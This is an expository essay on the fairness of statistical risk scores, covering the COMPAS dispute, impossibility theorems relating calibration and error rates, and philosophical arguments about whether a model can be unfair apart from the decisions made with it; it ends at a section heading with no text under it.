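# Whether a risk score's fairness can be judged apart from the decisions made with it

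## Risk scores, thresholds and the COMPAS dispute

A risk score is a statistical model's estimate of the probability that a person will have some outcome, such as a new arrest, a stroke or a missed loan payment. Courts, hospitals and lenders use these scores to help decide whom to detain, whom to treat first and whom to lend to. Since 2016, many researchers in computer science, law and philosophy have asked when a risk score is fair to different groups, such as Black and white defendants. Much of their disagreement is about whether to judge the model's estimates or what people do with them.

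### From a score to a decision

Suppose a model gives 100 defendants a score of 0.3, and 30 of them go on to reoffend. The score was accurate for the group, but the model could not have picked out the 30 because it had no information that separated them from the other 70.

A risk score estimates a person's true risk, meaning the actual probability of the outcome given the information the model has about them. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, call approximating the true risk the fundamental aim of risk modelling. A score can miss the true risk and still match the overall reoffending rate. If the model's data include employment history, for example, 50 of the 100 defendants might have steady jobs and a true risk of 0.1, while the other 50 have a true risk of 0.5. One would expect 30 of them to reoffend (5 plus 25), so a score of 0.3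 for everyone matches the overall rate but is wrong for every defendant. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that a bank could exploit this on purpose by scoring applicants on neighbourhood alone and ignoring their income and credit history. It could then refuse loans to creditworthy members of a minority while its scores still matched the default rates.

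A risk score affects a defendant only when someone acts on it. The simplest way to do so is to set a threshold and treat people differently if they score at or above it. Suppose 100 defendants each score 0.3, and 30 of them would reoffend if released. With a threshold of 0.3, a court detains all 100, including the 70 who would not have reoffended. With a threshold of 0.31, a court using the same model releases all 100, and 30 reoffend. Which threshold makes sense depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which data on reoffending cannot determine. If needlessly detaining someone is k times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends, then the expected harm is k(1 − p) from detaining a person with risk p and p from releasing them. Detention therefore does less expected harm when p is above k/(k + 1), which is 0.5 for k = 1 and about 0.91 for k = 10.

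Often there is no fixed threshold, and a judge or doctor weighs the score with everything else in the file before deciding. The decision policy is the rule or practice that turns scores and other considerations into actions.

### The basic measures

Y is 1 for a person who has the outcome and 0 for a person who does not, G is the person's group, R is the risk score and t is the threshold. The debate concerns a few quantities defined with these variables.

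- Base rate: P(Y = 1 | G = g). This is the share of group g for whom the outcome occurs.
- Calibration by group: P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r, for every score r and every group g. Within each group, of the people with a score of r, a share r have the outcome.
- False positive rate: P(R ≥ t | Y = 0, G = g). Of the people in the group who do not have the outcome, this is the share who land at or above the threshold anyway.
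- True positive rate: P(R ≥ t | Y = 1, G = g). Of the people who do have the outcome, this is the share at or above the threshold. The remainder make up the false negative rate.
- Equalized odds: P(R ≥ t | Y = y, G = a) = P(R ≥ t | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1. Both groups have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate.
- Positive predictive value: P(Y = 1 | R ≥ t, G = g). Of the people in the group at or above the threshold, this is the share who have the outcome.

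The base rate and calibration don't depend on the threshold t, but the other four measures can change whenever t changes. Calibration is how often the outcome occurs among people with a given score, which is useful to a judge who has a defendant's score and doesn't yet know the outcome. An error rate is how often people with a given outcome were misclassified, which matters to a defendant who stayed out of trouble and wants to know how likely such people were to be labeled high risk.

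### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its questionnaire covers topics such as prior arrests, work, housing and drug use, but not race. The vendor, Northpointe, reports scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

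In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation, "Machine Bias", which found COMPAS biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, matched them to later criminal records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They set the threshold at 5, so that medium and high scores both counted as higher risk. One reason was that Northpointe's own guide said supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. The results for the two largest groups follow, with base rates calculated from the same counts.

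| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, then, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk label. Some critics thought 5 too low a threshold, but the gap does not go away at a higher one. (The base rates call for a little caution. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important problem in the way ProPublica had put together its two-year files.)

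Northpointe answered that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, as the last row of the table shows. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalyzed the scores and found that at each point on the scale, roughly the same share of Black and white defendants reoffended. Both sides had their numbers about right. ProPublica's complaint was about what happens to people once a court acts on a threshold, while the best reply to it was about what a score means. The two questions were not fully separate in the dispute, because Northpointe's own measure also needs a threshold, and ProPublica used its threshold as a stand-in for a decision without looking at whom the judges in Broward County actually detained.

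### Two impossibility results

Within months, mathematicians and statisticians had shown that the two sides' numbers were bound to clash. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, starts from a piece of bookkeeping. Take a group with base rate p and fix a threshold. The people correctly placed above it make up a share p × TPR of the group, where TPR is the true positive rate. If the positive predictive value is PPV, then for each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people above the threshold who do not have the outcome. Dividing by the share of the group without the outcome, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

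FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If PPV and TPR are equal across two groups but the base rates differ, the first factor differs, so the false positive rates must differ too. With a PPV of 0.6 and a TPR of 0.7 in both groups, a base rate of 51% produces a false positive rate of 49%, and a base rate of 39% produces one of 30%. So at any threshold where a higher-risk label is equally reliable for both groups, the label cannot satisfy equalized odds unless it makes no mistakes or catches nobody. Chouldechova concluded that the COMPAS gap was not a coincidence.

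*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a risk score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. The conditions apply to the score itself, without any threshold. The score must be calibrated by group, the average score of people who have the outcome must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who do not have it.

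Their argument is short. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome, just as 100 scores of 0.3 add up to 30. Let x be the average score of the people without the outcome and y the average score of the people with it. In a group with base rate p, then,

(1 − p)x + py = p

For each value of p this is a straight line, and the lines for two different base rates cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, the three conditions can't all hold when base rates differ. If people who reoffend have an average score of 0.6 in both groups, calibration requires the average among people who do not reoffend to be 0.42 in a group with a base rate of 51% and 0.26 in a group with a base rate of 39%. This is true whether a computer or a panel of judges assigned the scores. Requiring the three conditions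 to hold only approximately doesn't help much, because the theorem also has an approximate version.

The severity of the conflict depends on the model's accuracy. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows this for scores that are calibrated over the whole population, though not necessarily within each group. It adds up the differences between the groups in calibration and in average scores, weighting each by the number of people it affects. The total always equals the model's mean squared error (the average squared distance between score and outcome) multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the outcome falls on the groups. This measure is one group's share of the people who have the outcome minus its share of those who do not. In ProPublica's counts for the two groups, Black defendants were 66% of those with a new arrest and 55% of the rest, so the measure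 is about 0.12. A change to the model that leaves its error the same can therefore only shift unfairness among these differences, while a more accurate model reduces the total. A small total can still hide large differences, however, because differences in opposite directions cancel.

### What the theorems leave open

ProPublica reported the new results under the headline "Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say", and many readers have since taken them to mean that calibrated scores can never lead to equalized odds when base rates differ. Petersen and colleagues call this a misconception. It comes from applying calibration to the scores and equalized odds to the yes-or-no decisions based on them, whereas the theorems hold only if both criteria apply to the scores or both apply to the decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues show a conflict between calibration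 and average scores, and Chouldechova shows one between error rates and the reliability of a label. In the first version of her paper, Chouldechova (2016) said that calibration makes the label equally reliable in both groups, which would have connected the two results. She dropped the claim in the 2017 revision and said that a label based on a calibrated score can be less reliable for one group than for the other.

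In an invented example, two groups of 400 people have base rates of 50% and 25%, and the model uses just two scores in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 25% |
| Higher score | 0.75 (200 people, 150 with the outcome) | 0.5 (150 people, 75 with the outcome) |
| Lower score | 0.25 (200 people, 50 with the outcome) | 0.1 (250 people, 25 with the outcome) |
| True positive rate at threshold 0.4 | 75% | 75% |
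| False positive rate at threshold 0.4 | 25% | 25% |

The scores are calibrated within each group, the base rates are far apart, and a single threshold of 0.4 yields equalized odds. Both theorems still hold. The average score among people with the outcome is 0.625 in group A and 0.4 in group B, so the averages that Kleinberg and colleagues compare are unequal. People above the threshold have the outcome 75% of the time in group A and 50% of the time in group B, so the label that Chouldechova considers is not equally reliable. If the threshold is raised to 0.6, equalized odds no longer holds, because nobody in group B is above the threshold while group A's error rates are unchanged.

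A score satisfies separation if, among people with the same outcome, it has the same distribution in both groups. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) describe this as equal error rates at every threshold, and prove that when base rates differ, only a perfect score can satisfy separation and be calibrated by group. In that case, an imperfect calibrated score may satisfy equalized odds at one threshold, but not at every threshold.

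*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) works out when calibrated risk scores can produce equal error rates across groups at a threshold t. There must be a way to divide people into those above and below the threshold that gives the groups equal error rates. Within each group, the share with the outcome must also be at least t among the people placed above the threshold and less than t among those placed below it. Each person's score can then be the share for their side of the threshold in their own group, as in the example above. The condition is easier to meet when the data predict the outcome better. Reich and Vijaykumar tested the approach on the Broward County scores. They converted the ten-point scale to probabilities, set the threshold at 0.54, and adjusted the scores separately for each racial group. This removed the gap in error rates and kept the scores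 calibrated.

The adjustment moves some people to a different score at random, so the new scores track true risk less closely than the old ones could. Equal error rates also generally require different decisions from those the best available estimates would support, and Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that calibration does not lessen this conflict. Corbett-Davies and Goel treat the conflict as a reason not to aim for equal error rates. If true risks are distributed differently in two groups, a model that gave everyone's true risk exactly would still produce different error rates at a common threshold, and forcing the rates together can mean treating low-risk members of one group as high-risk. Petersen and colleagues make a similar argument against separation, using an example in which the groups have base rates of two thirds and one third and the model gives everyone exactly their true risk.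 The model ranks people equally well in both groups and is calibrated in both, but it violates separation. People who want a score to report true risk have little reason to call that model unfair, though those who will bear the consequences of the threshold may want to know more.

### Two things to judge

Chouldechova works out what those consequences could be under a simple policy in which a higher-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference between the groups is that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, a twelve-month increase for the label would add about two and a half months more, on average, to the sentences of Black defendants who do not reoffend than to those of white defendants who do not reoffend. By contrast, high scores on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a tool of the American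 federal courts, are meant to direct people towards help in staying out of trouble. Under a policy like that, the same gap in false positives would mean that more Black defendants got help they did not need. Hardly anyone would judge the two policies alike, even though the scores and error rates could be identical.

Decision fairness concerns who receives which benefit or burden, while model fairness concerns only the scores, the groups and the outcomes, and assumes no decision policy. Writers disagree about whether a model can be judged fair without knowing what a court, a hospital or a bank will do with it. Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, holds that a predictive algorithm may be perfectly fair even if people use its predictions for bad ends. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) similarly notes that a calibrated score can be part of an unfair decision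 process if the thresholds are wrong. Petersen and colleagues go further and want the model assessed independently of its use. Others doubt that an estimate can be fair or unfair to anybody before someone acts on it.

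## The case for judging the model separately, and the reply that only decisions can be unfair

Separate evaluation means judging a model's fairness independently of the fairness of decisions made with it. Petersen and colleagues give four reasons for it, most of which concern what people don't yet know, or can't agree on, when they assess a risk score's fairness.

### Reasons for leaving the decision out

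The threshold may be unknown or keep changing. A hospital that buys a model to predict which patients will get worse may not have settled how high a score a patient needs to get an intensive care bed, and the threshold could depend on how many beds are free that week. Since error rates change with the threshold, an evaluator has to consider the whole range. This is a good reason to look at more than one threshold, but an evaluator could do that and still be thinking only about decisions.

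Error rates also depend on assumptions about how bad each kind of error is. An evaluator who compares groups of defendants at a threshold of 0.5 is treating a needless detention as just as bad as a release that ends in a new crime. A defence lawyer and a police chief would probably choose different thresholds. Calibration by group avoids this disagreement because it needs no threshold.

A separate check can also help find what went wrong. If a bank refuses too many women who would have repaid, its scores may be too low for women, or its threshold may be so strict that it shuts out most people with irregular incomes, many of them women. The refusals look the same either way, but someone who has checked the scores separately will know whether to retrain the model or talk to the people who set the threshold.

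Sometimes there is also no formal decision rule to examine. A judge who reads a score alongside a case file doesn't say which score would have changed the outcome, so nobody can count false positives without inventing a threshold. The score still matters, because a label of "high risk" could cover both 0.55 and 0.95, and the judge can see how much doubt is left only from the number.

These are practical reasons to check scores separately, and someone who thinks only decisions can be unfair could accept nearly all of them. They don't prove that a score can be unfair to somebody before anyone uses it.

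### Equal epistemic value

Petersen and colleagues reason that the purpose of a risk model is to estimate true risk, so an evaluator who leaves out the decision can compare only how well the model does this for each group. They call a model fair if it provides similar epistemic value to all the groups of interest. Epistemic value is how much a score helps its user learn the true risks of the people in a group.

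They divide this into two requirements. The scores should be about equally well calibrated in each group, and they should have about the same discriminative ability, which is how well a score ranks people who have the outcome above those who do not. "Discriminative" here does not refer to unfair discrimination. Neither requirement is enough alone. A model that gives every defendant the base rate of their group is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a judge distinguish between defendants in the same group. A model that gives 0.51 to everyone who will reoffend and 0.49 to everyone else ranks people perfectly, but it is badly calibrated, because everyone given 0.51 reoffends and no one given 0.49 does.

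It is less clear who receives the value. The judge is the one who learns something from a defendant's score. A more accurate score tends to help defendants whose true risk is low and hurt those whose true risk is high. A bank that gets better at spotting future defaulters among its Black applicants may lend to more of those who would repay and reject more of those who would default, and whether the group benefits overall depends partly on the bank's threshold. Equal epistemic value means that a model describes the groups equally well, and any conclusion about how the groups fare needs a further argument.

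Some philosophers also doubt that fairness requires calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not ordinarily regard a lack of calibration in hiring as unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. The comparison lends this view some support but does not settle the question, because employers seldom state a probability that an applicant will do well. Applicants therefore have little chance to notice when an employer's 70% means a different chance of success for men than for women, and they might well complain if they could.

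### A predictive model and a decision function

Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, gives separate evaluation a more formal basis. He divides an algorithmic decision system into a predictive model, which turns a person's data into a probability, and a decision function, which uses that probability, and sometimes the data too, to choose an action based on how good or bad the possible results would be. In his example, a bank's model assigns Alice, who earns $35,000 a year and has never paid late, a 14.8% probability of default. The bank refuses anyone at 30% or above, so Alice gets her loan. The bank could change that threshold without changing anyone's probability.

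Beigang points out that we can judge a prediction by its accuracy and a decision by its expected utility, but not the other way around. He thinks different moral standards apply to each as well, and that predictions should be free of bias while decisions should distribute benefits and burdens justly.

Two examples of employers illustrate the difference between these standards. In the first, an employer believes that women can't work hard and counts this against a female applicant, but hires her anyway because the male applicant's record is so weak. The belief is objectionable, but the outcome isn't. In the second, an employer knows that new staff do better if a parent has worked at the company for years, and prefers such applicants. The belief is true, but the policy shuts out many non-Christian applicants who are just as talented, because their parents are often recent immigrants.

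Beigang then works through two invented data sets. In the first, the authorities will monitor people with a criminal past more closely if their predicted probability of committing another crime is above 0.7. The model's only input is where they live, and it assigns 0.2 to everyone in one neighbourhood and 0.8 to everyone in the other.

| | White people | Non-white people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 4 |
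| Commit another crime | 2 | 2 |
| Average score of those who do | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average score of those who do not | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Monitored more closely | 1 | 3 |

Half of each group goes on to offend, yet non-white people have higher scores whether they offend or not. Beigang tests the model by a version of equalized odds that compares average scores, and the model fails. To test the decision function, he imagines perfect predictions, with a score of 1 for everyone who will offend and 0 for everyone else. He also assumes, for the example, that people who will offend deserve the extra monitoring. The 0.7 rule would then select exactly the people who deserve it, so the fault lies with the model. Fixing the model means making its predictions for non-white people more accurate, which would presumably take better information than an address.

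Changing the threshold would not help here. A threshold of 0.8 or higher would flag no one, one below 0.2 would flag everyone, and anything in between would leave the result unchanged. This isn't true of every biased model. With a finer scale, the authorities could often even out the error rates by using a different threshold for each group. But the scores would be as misleading as before, and the next agency to use them would have the same problem.

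The example is also awkward for the standard of equal epistemic value. In each group, the scores are off by 0.15 on average from the rate at which people with that score offend. The model also ranks people equally well in both groups. Pairing each person who offends with each person of the same group who does not gives four pairs per group, and the model puts two in the right order and ties the other two. An evaluator who compared only the size of the errors would therefore find nothing wrong, even though the model overestimates the risk of non-white people and underestimates that of white people. Checking for strict calibration by group would reveal this. But to say which group the errors hurt, one has to know that a high score leads to monitoring rather than to help, which is a fact about the decision.

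Beigang's other data set concerns university admissions. The model gives applicants with a high-school grade of A or B a 0.8 probability of success, and everyone else 0.4. The university admits those above 0.7.

| | Applicants without dyslexia | Applicants with dyslexia |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 4 |
| Would succeed at university | 2 | 1 |
| Average score of those who would | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average score of those who would not | 0.4 | 0.4 |
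| Admitted | 2 | 1 |

This model passes the same test, because applicants who would succeed have the same average score in both groups, as do applicants who would not. But if a learning difficulty should not affect anyone's chance of a place, the result is unjust, because half of one group is admitted and a quarter of the other. Better predictions can't fix this, since a model that predicted every student's results perfectly would lead to the same three admissions. Beigang suggests changing the decision function instead, perhaps by setting a lower threshold for applicants with dyslexia.

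But the three rejected applicants with dyslexia all have a score of 0.4, so a threshold low enough to admit one would admit all three, and by assumption none of them would reach the required grades. Whether the university should admit them anyway depends a good deal on why they would fail. If more time in exams or better teaching would let them pass, the university can change the outcome the model was predicting, and the old scores are then little help in deciding whether to admit them.

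The verdict that the model is fair also depends on convenient data. The groups have base rates of 50% and 25%, and the average scores match only because the model separates the successful students from the others perfectly. In a data set where that was impossible, a model that gave every applicant's true probability of success would fail Beigang's test, while Petersen and colleagues could call it fair. Beigang uses equalized odds as an illustration and leaves the choice of criterion open. So people can agree to judge the model separately and still disagree about whether it is fair.

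### Fair predictions and just allocations

In *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, Kuppler and colleagues (2022) draw nearly the same distinction, but they reserve "fairness" for the prediction and "justice" for the principle by which an institution distributes benefits and burdens. For predictions they propose error fairness, which requires that a model's errors do not depend systematically on people's characteristics, including characteristics missing from the data. This is stricter than comparing a few groups, because a model's predictions could be correct on average for women but too low for women who work part-time. They call an allocation principle just if it comes close to a well-supported principle of justice, such as equality, desert, need or efficiency.

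Kuppler and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends to the applicants with the highest predicted probability of repaying. They consider this principle just because it approximates giving loans to those who deserve them. But if the model underestimates how often women repay, a woman's rejection can be just and unfair at the same time. They conclude that fairness and justice do not conflict, and that an institution can have both.

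This works because they are judging the bank's rule, not the loans it makes. A woman who would have repaid but is turned away hasn't received what she deserves, however sound the rule may be. Beigang's test of the decision function has the same limitation, since it assumes perfect predictions, which no real bank has. To find out whether the loans are just, someone has to look at the model and the rule together.

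Whether a complaint belongs under "fairness" or "justice" matters little here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* treats that question as a dispute about terms and covers complaints of both kinds. It is harder to say whether the choice of what to predict belongs to the model or to the decision. The employer who favours the children of long-serving staff could have a flawless model of how profitable each applicant will be. Beigang objects that profitability is the wrong thing to hire by, and he counts this as a fault in the decision. But someone has to choose the outcome before training the model, and a test of the model's accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

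*Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) considers models trained to predict past decisions, such as whom a company hired. Such a model will reproduce whatever bias the earlier managers had. The paper proposes instead predicting the decision each person deserves, given their actions, efforts or abilities, so that a more accurate model is automatically a fairer one. This removes the conflict between accuracy and fairness, but someone still has to answer the moral question of what people deserve before a model can predict it.

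### The objection that a prediction has no consequences

Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024), in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, agree with Beigang that only predictions, not decisions, can be assessed for accuracy, but they reach a different conclusion about fairness. They argue that fairness concerns what happens to people's lives, and a prediction changes nobody's life until someone acts on it. So only the whole decision system, meaning the model together with the way people use it, can be fair or unfair. On this view, discrimination involving COMPAS occurs when judges base decisions on its scores, not in the model itself. A researcher who calls a model fair has assumed, often without saying so, that particular scores lead to particular decisions.

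They illustrate the gap between score and decision with a bank. Let p be the probability that an applicant repays, α the bank's profit if they do, β its loss if they don't, and γ what the bank could earn by investing the money elsewhere. The expected return from lending is pα − (1 − p)β, so lending is the better choice when

p > (β + γ)/(α + β)

If the bank makes 10 on a good loan, loses 40 on a bad one and could earn nothing elsewhere, it should lend to people whose probability of repaying is above 0.8. If it raises its interest rate so that a good loan earns 20, the threshold falls to about 0.67, provided customers repay as often as before. An applicant with a probability of 0.75 is now acceptable, and the error rates in each group may have changed too, even though the model has not.

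The objection that only decisions can be unfair is plainly right when a model is called fair because its error rates are equal at some threshold, since that claim assumes a use. Calibration by group doesn't assume one, and Scantamburlo and colleagues accept that calibration is more a property of the model than of its use. They could still ask why poor calibration for one group is unfair and not just inaccurate. Petersen and colleagues can answer that a risk model is supposed to estimate true risk, and a model poorly calibrated for one group does this less well for that group. That explains why the model is bad for those people, but explaining why they have a grievance seems to require some thought about what the scores are for.

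The objection's weak point is its first premise, that fairness is only about consequences. If that is true, the employer who looks down on women but hires the female applicant has done nothing unfair to her, and many people would disagree. Scantamburlo and colleagues limit their argument to fairness between groups in the results of decisions and leave procedural definitions aside. The premise is reasonable within that limit, but it can't show that there is no other kind of unfairness, because the limit already excludes the most likely candidate, procedural unfairness.

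They also reject the division of labour that Kuppler and colleagues propose. They think a theory of distributive justice should guide the choice of fairness criterion for the whole system, and that the model's only purpose is to inform the person deciding. Even so, they want much the same from the model as Petersen and colleagues do. If the decision rule is fixed, errors far from the threshold do no harm, because the decision would be the same without them. If the rule has not been set, or its details may change, they hold that the model must work over the full range of probabilities. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) takes a middle position, proposing to enforce fairness only among the scores where the decision threshold might fall. So when nobody knows how a score will be used, both sides have reason to run many of the same tests, but they disagree about whether a bad result is already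 unfair or only a warning.

### When people act on their own scores

Scantamburlo and colleagues note that their argument doesn't directly apply when people use predictions to make decisions about themselves, as with a recommender system. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, had already used such a case to ask when poor calibration is discriminatory.

Ann and Bob use a film service that gives each film a score, which they treat as the probability that they will enjoy it. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and skipping a film is worth 0. The expected value of watching a film with true probability p is therefore p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so they should watch it if p is above 0.5. The scores are correct for Ann and for women generally. If her films' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she gains an average of 0.25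 per film scored, which is the most anyone could get. The scores are unreliable for Bob and other men. If a film he has a 0.3 chance of enjoying gets a score of 0.6, he watches it and can expect to lose 0.4. If a film he has a 0.8 chance of enjoying gets a score of 0.4, he skips it and misses an expected gain of 0.6.

Bob escapes harm only if every wrong score happens to fall on the right side of 0.5. Other men could still be harmed, because some of them have better alternatives. A man who could spend the evening with a book worth 0.5 to him should watch only films with a probability above 0.75, so a different set of errors will mislead him. Equal error rates wouldn't protect men either. Suppose the service wrongly recommends films equally often to both sexes, but the true probabilities are around 0.1 for the men's films and 0.4 for the women's. Each mistake then leaves a man worse off by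 0.8 and a woman by 0.2.

Loi and Heitz conclude that the service discriminates against men. This is a good case for separate evaluation because the service doesn't decide what Bob will watch and can't know everyone's threshold, so the evaluation should check whether its scores are right. But Bob's complaint is still about his wasted evenings, and if nobody looked at the scores, it would be hard to say who had suffered.

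For contrast, Loi and Heitz describe a judge who starts with calibrated scores and sets different thresholds for men and women to equalize the error rates. The label "high risk" then means something different for each sex. Loi and Heitz count only the harm to people who stay in prison although they would not have reoffended. Men and women in this position face the same chance of the mistake, so neither group is worse off, and there is no discrimination by Loi and Heitz's definition. They take the pair of examples to show that the moral importance of calibration depends on use. The judge's case supports this less strongly than the film case does, because the underlying scores are calibrated for both groups and only the label is not. It leaves open whether a badly calibrated score could be as harmless as this label.

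### Predictive justice

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone give the most direct reply to the view that only decisions can be unfair. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), they argue that moral standards apply to predictions themselves, as well as to the decisions that follow. They place themselves between people who would give up on abstract fairness criteria and try to build a just society, and people who want engineers to look after performance and leave social costs to policy-makers.

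One proposed principle is that a model is just only if it cannot be made to work better for systematically disadvantaged groups without making it disproportionately worse for advantaged ones. Suppose a diagnostic model is right about 90% of patients from an advantaged group and 80% of patients from a disadvantaged one. If more data would raise the lower figure to 88% without changing the other, the model is unjust. If the only way to raise the lower figure to 81% would reduce the advantaged group's to 60%, the gap does not make the model unjust.

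Improvements of the first kind do exist. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) explains that a model that is too simple may fit the majority but not a minority whose data look different. Giving the model a patient's sex, for example, can help it predict which symptoms the patient is likely to have. Developers can also give a minority's records more weight in training, which need not make the model less accurate for the majority.

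Lazar and Stone focus on underperformance that developers could avoid, and they care about its cause. Some gaps have an innocent cause, which makes them less unjust. For example, even a perfect model of true risk can produce different error rates. But some exam-monitoring software works badly on darker skin partly because camera makers treated lighter skin as normal. Lazar and Stone think that much of what people use to measure and represent the world, from sensors to medical research, works better for those who are already better off. A developer who accepts the resulting gap goes along with an old injustice and helps to keep it in place. The wrong is worse when a government or a large technology company endorses the model than when a small contractor does.

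Lazar and Stone's principle differs from Petersen and colleagues' standard of equal epistemic value in ways that would matter to a developer. Taken literally, a developer could meet that standard by making a model worse for the group it serves best, which Lazar and Stone's principle gives no reason to do. Their principle also does not protect an advantaged group for which a model happens to work badly, since it is about background injustice and not equality as such. For the same reason, Lazar and Stone are unimpressed by idealised examples like Hedden's, which involve coins and no history of injustice.

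Whether the reply that only decisions can be unfair answers Scantamburlo and colleagues depends on which of their grounds one accepts. One is that a bad model helps to sustain injustice. That is an appeal to consequences, even if they are spread across a whole society and can't be traced to any one loan or sentence. Another is that developers owe disadvantaged groups a remedy for past neglect. This doesn't depend on consequences in the same way, but anyone who relies on it has to explain why those groups would be owed a better model that nobody was going to use.

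Lazar and Stone also accuse their opponents of circular reasoning. An institution often defends a decision by citing a prediction. If it judged the prediction by the decisions it would lead to, the defence rests partly on what it is supposed to defend. In Beigang's university example, staff might raise the scores of applicants with dyslexia until the admissions looked right, then justify those admissions by saying that the model predicted the applicants would succeed. They would be presenting a choice about justice as if it were evidence. Lazar and Stone also worry that engineers who adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process.

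Judging a model by its use is circular when people alter the estimates to get a result and then cite those estimates to support it. The charge doesn't apply to everyone who judges a model this way. A bank that checks its decisions against who actually repaid has independent evidence. So does a university that leaves the scores alone and openly adopts a lower threshold, which is how Scantamburlo and colleagues mostly expect institutions to deal with unfairness.

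Lazar and Stone propose testing a model over a range of reasonable thresholds and leaving the choice among them to whoever has the authority to decide. As they say, this mitigates the circularity, but someone still has to decide which thresholds are reasonable, and for a cancer test or a bail hearing that means thinking about the harm mistakes would do. Their judgement of the model therefore still depends on some thought about decisions, though not on any particular decision. They also accept that it matters more for outcomes and procedures to be just than for predictions to be.

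### Whether a belief can wrong someone

This dispute draws on an older one about whether people can wrong each other by what they believe. Miranda Fricker has argued that disbelieving someone out of prejudice is an injustice. Rima Basu has argued that a belief about another person can itself wrong them, whatever the believer goes on to do, which philosophers call doxastic wronging. On Basu's view, a doctor who privately assumes that a patient is exaggerating her pain may have wronged her, even if he gives her the same treatment as everyone else.

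If that is right, the claim that there is no unfairness before a decision looks much weaker. Scantamburlo and colleagues defer the debate and treat an unjust belief as equivalent to a decision rule in the decision-maker's mind. This suits their framework but comes close to assuming the answer, because the doctor's belief is supposed to be wrong even if it would never affect what he does. Lazar and Stone describe predictive injustice as related to doxastic wronging.

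A model has no literal beliefs, as Beigang notes, so it can't wrong anyone in the way the doctor does. The people who endorse its predictions might, which is perhaps why Lazar and Stone pay attention to how powerful those people are. If every unwelcome prediction were a wrong, most doctors and insurers would be doing wrong, because they draw statistical conclusions about people all the time. Lazar and Stone avoid this conclusion by objecting instead to poor performance that developers could have improved. That leaves them with less to say about a model that is very accurate because the injustice it draws on is so regular.

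### Evidence that depends on injustice

*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) examines that kind of accuracy by comparing two ways of deciding where to send police patrols. One uses historical crime data to predict where crime will occur, and the other uses cameras, spread evenly across the city, to find suspects after someone reports a violent crime. Both send more police to minority neighbourhoods, where segregation and disinvestment have led to more crime, and both expose innocent residents there to more stops and searches. Yet many people see the predictive system as less fair, even if the police adjust it to match the cameras' false positive rate.

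Loi and colleagues argue that Lazar and Stone's principle can't explain this, because both systems operate in the same unjust society. Their own explanation rests on a test of whether the evidence would still help to locate crime in a similar world without the injustice. Camera footage would still help, but past crime figures mostly would not, since crime would probably be spread more evenly without segregation and poverty. The exceptions are places like a nightlife district or a busy station, where crowds, alcohol or distraction would attract crime in a just society too. A predictive system that relied only on such places would pass the test.

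The test concerns the model's evidence and needs no threshold, which seems to support judging the model separately. However, Loi and colleagues say that authorities should be more cautious about using evidence that fails the test to punish or restrict people, and they discuss supportive uses separately. A city could respond to the same forecast by sending armed officers to a street or by redesigning the street to make crime harder to commit. The test can therefore reveal a problem with the model's evidence, but how serious that problem is depends on how the forecast is used. The test is also difficult to apply, because nobody can observe how crime would be distributed in a just version of Chicago. An evaluator would have to rely on disputed theories about the causes of crime.

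An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) makes a broader criticism. It draws on John Rawls to suggest that treating people as free means giving them reasons and taking their own claims seriously. An institution that governs by prediction may fail to do this even if its data are unbiased and its outcomes are fair, in which case improving the model or the threshold would not be enough.

Loi and colleagues consider the related worry that prediction fails to respect people as agents. They reply that human behaviour is predictable because surroundings, psychology and character influence it, and that on most accounts of free will this doesn't make people any less free. That seems right about prediction itself, but it is a weaker answer to a defendant who wants to know why he is in jail. He could dispute a claim about something he did, but if he was jailed because of a score of 0.8, he may only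 be able to dispute the model.

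## Measuring a score's fairness without a threshold

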